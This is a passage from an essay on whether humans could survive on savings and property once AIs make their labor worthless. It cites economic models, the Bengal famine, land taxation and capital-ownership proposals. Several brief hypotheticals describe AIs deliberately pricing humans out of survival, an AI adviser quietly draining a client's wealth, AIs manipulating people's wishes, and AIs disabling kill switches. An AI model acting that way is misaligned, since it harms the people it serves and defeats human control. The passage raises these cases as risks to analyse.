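If her costs are 10,000, her return is 8 percent and costs rise by 5 percent a year, she needs about 333,000. In the first year she earns about 26,700, spends 10,000 and saves the rest, which brings her wealth to about 350,000. That is 5 percent more than she started with, and her costs have also risen by 5 percent, to 10,500. If she starts with less, she eventually runs out of money.

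If she instead earns 5 percent while costs rise by 8 percent, no sum will last forever. The same 333,000 runs out in about 25 years, ten times as much in about 85, and a hundred times as much in about 164.

Most people have far less than 333,000 of any major currency. The Swiss bank UBS estimated in its *Global Wealth Report* for 2025 that about two in five adults in the 56 markets it covered had less than $10,000, and more than four in five had less than $100,000. According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 percent of its wealth. Many of them live on much less than 10,000 a year, which they earn by working. If AIs made their labor worthless, they would have almost nothing to live on, even if their property rights were perfectly respected.

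### Machines that bid for land and energy

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017) why living costs might rise above human incomes. At first, AIs mostly need things like silicon, which people have little other use for, and people gain from cheaper goods. As AIs multiply, they also compete with people for energy and for land, which is in fixed supply, and prices rise beyond what most people can pay. People might not starve, but they might have fewer children because they could not afford the space and education they wanted for them, and the population would shrink.

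Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives this argument a mathematical form. He treats humans and machines alike. Both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labor. In the simplest version, output is

*Y* = *T*ᵅ(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)¹⁻ᵅ.

Here *T* is a resource in fixed supply, such as land, and α is the share of income that goes to its owners. *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ measure how productive each is. A human needs *s*ₕ a year to survive, and a machine needs *s*ₘ. Starting from an economy with only humans, a machine adds more than its own upkeep if

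(1 − α)*A*ₘ/*s*ₘ > *A*ₕ/*s*ₕ.

Machines can support a larger human population than could live without them if the machines receive only their upkeep and humans get the rest of the income, including all the rent from land. If landowners receive half of all income, a machine must also do more than twice as much work as a human for each unit of upkeep.

Korinek then supposes that machines keep improving and concludes that the human population falls toward zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that humans keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep, so that AIs have no property rights of their own. The second is that AIs have no use for any of the fixed resources that people live on. The third is that AIs need something that only human labor can help to make.

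Assadi wants AIs to own property and expects human labor to become worthless, which rules out the first and third conditions. Human survival would then depend on AIs not wanting land or energy.

But Korinek's slides state the result without a proof, and his paper with Stiglitz describes a way to avoid it. Humans already own some of the land. If they never sold it, they could keep growing food on it without having to outbid data centers, however expensive land became. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation". Energy is harder to reserve because people use it up, so humans would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year, or an income that rose with its price.

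*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) uses horses to illustrate what can happen to a species that others no longer need. Horses and people benefited each other for centuries, until tractors replaced horses on farms and the horse population collapsed. Korinek also points out that machines already use a good deal of what the economy makes. Investment took about 18 percent of American spending in 2018, compared with 68 percent for household consumption. Horses owned no farmland, however, so their fate is a better guide to what might happen to people who live by their labor than to people who own land.

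### When cheaper goods make homes dearer

Later models help explain when abundance would leave people worse off. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine an economy that gradually automates more tasks but depends on a resource in fixed supply. In their model, wages rise with automation up to a point and then fall. They expect microchips to be the main shortage in the near future, but that shortage need not last, because factories can make more chips.

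*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues that cheap automated goods push up the price of things in fixed supply only if they leave people with more money to spend on those things. Suppose each household in a town spends 10,000 a year, half on manufactured goods and half on rent, and automation cuts the price of the goods by nine-tenths. If households buy the same goods as before, each has 4,500 left over. They may then bid against one another for the same homes until rents reach 9,500, in which case landlords collect all the savings and tenants are no better off. If households instead keep spending 5,000 on goods and get ten times as many, rents stay where they were.

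An economy can also grow while less of its output reaches people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents use resources for purposes nobody has checked, leaving less for human consumption and investment. If output doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 but the agents' use rises from 100 to 1,300, people are left with 700 instead of 900. The model also has a stable outcome, in which output grows fast enough to cover the agents' needs and let people consume much more.

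Jan Kulveit and colleagues also argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that businesses may stop making some of the things humans need if humans do only a small part of the world's spending. This is a problem for the wealth condition, which assumes that a living is for sale at some price *c*. A person with savings may still be unable to buy a medicine that is no longer made.

### The Bengal famine

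Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) describes how people can starve when nobody has stolen from them. In 1943 famine killed between two and three million people in Bengal, then part of British India. By Sen's estimate, the rice supply was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But the war had brought large military spending to the province, and people who earned money from it could pay more for food. Others hoarded food because they feared a shortage. The price of rice in Calcutta nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943, while farm laborers' wages rose much less.

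The laborers still had everything they had owned before, including the right to sell their work, but their wages no longer bought enough rice. Sen used "entitlement" to mean what a person can lawfully obtain with what she owns and can do. Sharecroppers, who received part of the crop, suffered less than laborers paid in cash. The government also supplied cheap food to many workers in Calcutta. Sen wrote that "starvation deaths can reflect legality with a vengeance". In Calcutta, the law protected well-stocked shops from the people dying outside them.

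Some historians think that crop disease made the harvest much worse than Sen's figures suggest. Other provinces also restricted rice exports, and the authorities had removed boats and rice from coastal districts so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them. So a free market alone did not cause the famine. But people with enough money could eat even where food was scarce, and the army contractors who pushed up its price could do so without wanting anyone to die.

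The Bengal famine also shows why a reservation might not last. Many smallholders sold land to buy food, which left those who survived with less to live on afterward. Korinek and Stiglitz expect humans to be tempted to sell their land to AIs, because AIs may be more patient and able to earn more from it. They therefore suggest limiting people's freedom to sell.

### Taxes that everyone has to pay

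A landowner who refuses every offer may still have to pay tax. This is one form of lawful erosion, in which property holders lose their position through taxes, prices, bad bargains or changes of law without anyone openly violating their rights.

Suppose a woman owns a small apartment building on a site that a computing company would rent for 60,000 a year. A tax takes half of every site's rental value, so she owes 30,000 a year regardless of her income. If she can't pay, she has to sell. The company could easily pay the same tax. At a 5 percent return, the site would be worth 1,200,000 without the tax and 600,000 with it. If the tax took all of the rental value, as the American economist Henry George proposed in 1879, she couldn't afford to keep the site and would get nothing for the land if she sold.

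Some critics of Assadi's view expect AIs to deliberately make survival unaffordable for humans. An AI majority could tax land, or even the matter in people's bodies, beyond what humans could pay. Defenders answer that humans could own shares as well as land, and that the shares might gain value faster than the tax rose. They also argue that AIs would hold back for fear of becoming the next targets.

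That fear would protect humans less against a general tax than against robbery, because AIs would already be paying the tax. Suppose humans own a tenth of all land, and the government taxes land and spends the revenue on things that only AIs want. AIs as a group would get back what they paid, plus the tenth of the revenue that came from humans. AIs with a lot of land might still object if other AIs got most of the benefit.

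AIs would need political power to impose such a tax, and the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for them do not include a vote. If humans kept control of legislation, they could use the same tax to protect themselves. Korinek and Stiglitz favor taxing resources in fixed supply, such as land, because the tax does not reduce that supply, and they would use the money to compensate people whom machines had made worse off.

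### Bad bargains

People could also lose their wealth through contracts they had freely signed. The woman in the earlier example needed about 333,000 to live indefinitely on an 8 percent return. If an AI adviser takes 1 percent of her wealth each year in fees, her return falls to 7 percent and she needs 500,000. If it takes 3 percent, her return no longer exceeds the growth in her costs, and no amount is enough. She might never notice that anything was wrong, especially if she relied on another AI to check the adviser's work.

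Adults bargaining with far more capable AIs might be like children bargaining with adults. A five-year-old knows little about what things are worth, and adults can easily change what he wants, so most legal systems let children cancel their contracts. An AI that could influence people's wishes just as easily could persuade them to prefer a life that used less land, or to want no children, without having to lie to them about a price.

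The history of Native American reservations shows how quickly owners can lose land once they are free to sell it. In 1887 tribes held about 138 million acres. That year Congress began to divide reservations into family plots. Owners could eventually sell their plots, and from then on they had to pay tax on them. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy and restricted sales, about 48 million acres were left. Some of the loss came from fraud, which was common, and from the government opening what it called surplus land to settlers. But owners also sold tens of millions of acres or lost them for unpaid taxes, under laws that recognized their titles.

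Restrictions on selling also have drawbacks. An owner who cannot sell her land usually cannot borrow against it or move her money into something that is gaining value.

### Britain's landowners

Humans who lived off their property in an AI economy would be somewhat like Britain's landed class during industrialization. Landowners started with most of the country's wealth and controlled Parliament, but within two centuries they had lost most of their political power and much of their economic importance. New industries created new kinds of wealth, and outsiders who understood those industries captured much of the growth. Humans might fall behind in the same way if most new wealth came from AI-founded businesses that people could not easily invest in.

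Historians describe a slower and less uniform decline than this comparison suggests. Many landowners got richer during the first century of industrialization, because growing towns needed their food, coal and building land. In the 1870s fewer than 7,000 people still owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Their decline began when railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain. Wheat prices fell by more than half between the late 1870s and 1894, and English farm rents fell by about a quarter.

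New laws also weakened British landowners. In 1894 Parliament introduced a new tax on estates at death, with a top rate of 8 percent. The top rate had reached 40 percent by 1919 and 80 percent by 1949. Under an act of 1911, the House of Lords, which landowners dominated, could no longer block legislation permanently. The historian F. M. L. Thompson wrote that about a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921 as owners sold their land. John Beckett and Michael Turner later argued that the true figure was much lower.

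Landowners whose property was in demand in the new economy did well. The Grosvenor family owned fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, two of London's most expensive districts, and it is still one of the richest families in Britain. In 2019 the writer Guy Shrubsole estimated that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 percent of England.

The landed class therefore lost its position but not its means of survival. Cheap grain reduced landowners' rents but also made their food cheaper. In Korinek's model, land and energy would instead become more expensive for humans. Those who owned enough of both would be protected, like the Grosvenors, while the rest would have to pay the higher prices, like the Grosvenors' tenants.

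### Losses that no title covers

People whose property rights are honored can still lose their land to a changing climate. Kivalina, an Alaskan village of about 400 people, stands on a narrow strip of land that the sea is washing away, partly because the ice that once protected it from autumn storms now forms later. Nobody had challenged the villagers' right to their land, but in 2008 the village sued two dozen energy companies for their contribution to climate change. A federal court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2012.

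An AI economy could do similar harm on a much larger scale, because machines don't need breathable air or a climate suitable for crops. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If AIs used a hundred times as much, from nuclear fission or fusion, they would add about 4 watts of heat for every square meter of the Earth's surface, roughly the extra heating scientists expect from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At 10 percent growth a year, energy use would increase a hundredfold in less than fifty years.

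AIs could avoid much of this heating by generating power from sunlight that the Earth would absorb anyway, or by moving their computers into space. They would have a reason to do so if the heat damaged their own equipment, or if they had to compensate people for the harm. Ordinary property law would give them only a weak reason. A woman can sue a neighbor who poisons her well, but she would struggle to prove which of a million AIs had ruined her harvest. Laws against pollution could protect her better, if someone with power wanted to pass and enforce them.

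### A small share of a vast economy

The most hopeful reply is that humans would need only a tiny part of what AIs produced. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. If the economy grew to a million times its present size and humans owned a thousandth of it, their share would be about a thousand times the size of today's entire economy.

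But whether people could survive on that share depends on what it can buy. A thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply about nine times as much energy as people use now, before any losses in capturing it. A thousandth of the Earth's land would give each of today's 8 billion people about 18 square meters, whereas farming now uses almost 6,000 square meters per person. If land were a tenth of all wealth and people spent all their wealth on it, they could get about 180 square meters each. To live on that, they would have to grow food on much less land than they do now, perhaps indoors with cheap energy.

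AIs might also stop competing for the Earth once they could expand into space. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that the galaxy has about 400 billion stars. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that AIs might overcome one shortage after another, as people have done with some resources. But humans would have to survive on Earth until then, and competition for its land and energy might be worst just before AIs could easily expand elsewhere.

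Owning little would make humans safer from robbery but less able to outbid AIs for anything scarce. They would need enough land, energy and savings to live on, but not so much that robbing them became attractive. If the AI economy were large enough compared with human needs, humans could own much more than they needed before that happened.

High returns would help people who had something to invest. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains that in the past, owners could not keep accumulating capital profitably, because extra hammers are worth little without extra workers to use them. If machines can do the work, returns need not fall for this reason. In Alexander's deliberately extreme example, everyone receives $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold annually. Someone who invests half of one year's payment, $25,000, has $25 million a year later. But if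 the prices of land and energy also grew a thousandfold, the $25 million would buy no more of them than the $25,000 would have bought a year earlier.

### Spreading ownership

Governments could give people capital or income before their labor lost its value. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare several ways to do this by how much control each gives citizens over the machines that support them. A universal basic income gives citizens cash while others own the machines. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on their behalf and pays them the dividends. Under universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares directly and keeps receiving dividends even if the company moves abroad.

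Trammell and Ho ask why the state should give people shares when people could buy them with cash. People might save too little because they are used to earning wages. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few very rich owners, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. The law could keep people from giving away their future income by barring them from selling their shares or borrowing against later payments, as American law already does with Social Security.

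A basic income depends on lawmakers continuing to fund it. Alexander summarizes an argument that modern states look after their citizens partly because they need educated, productive workers, and that AI would remove this reason. Trammell and Ho think such fears may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labor has little market value, including disabled and elderly people, though the taxpayers who fund this support are human and expect to grow old themselves.

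Alaska's oil fund, which pays an annual dividend to every resident, shows how a government can reduce such a payment without taking anyone's property. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount, because the legislature had to approve the money each year like other spending. If residents had owned the fund's shares directly, they would have had a stronger claim.

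A tax on wealth could pay for redistribution. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) quotes Trammell and Patel as calling a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Alexander thinks democracies might well raise taxes until wealth grew more slowly than the economy, which would gradually make people equal. But for a person living on her savings, such a tax would also push her rate of return (*r*) below the economy's growth rate (*g*). If her living costs grew as fast as the economy, she would then depend on government payments.

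Trammell and Ho also discuss "kill switches", devices that would let citizens shut down or destroy some of the machines they owned. People whose work had no value could use the switches to withhold their machines, much as strikers withhold their work. Trammell and Ho recognize that building in ways to destroy critical infrastructure would be very risky. The switches would protect people by restoring some of their power to retaliate, and would work only as long as AIs could not disable them or build enough machines that lacked them.
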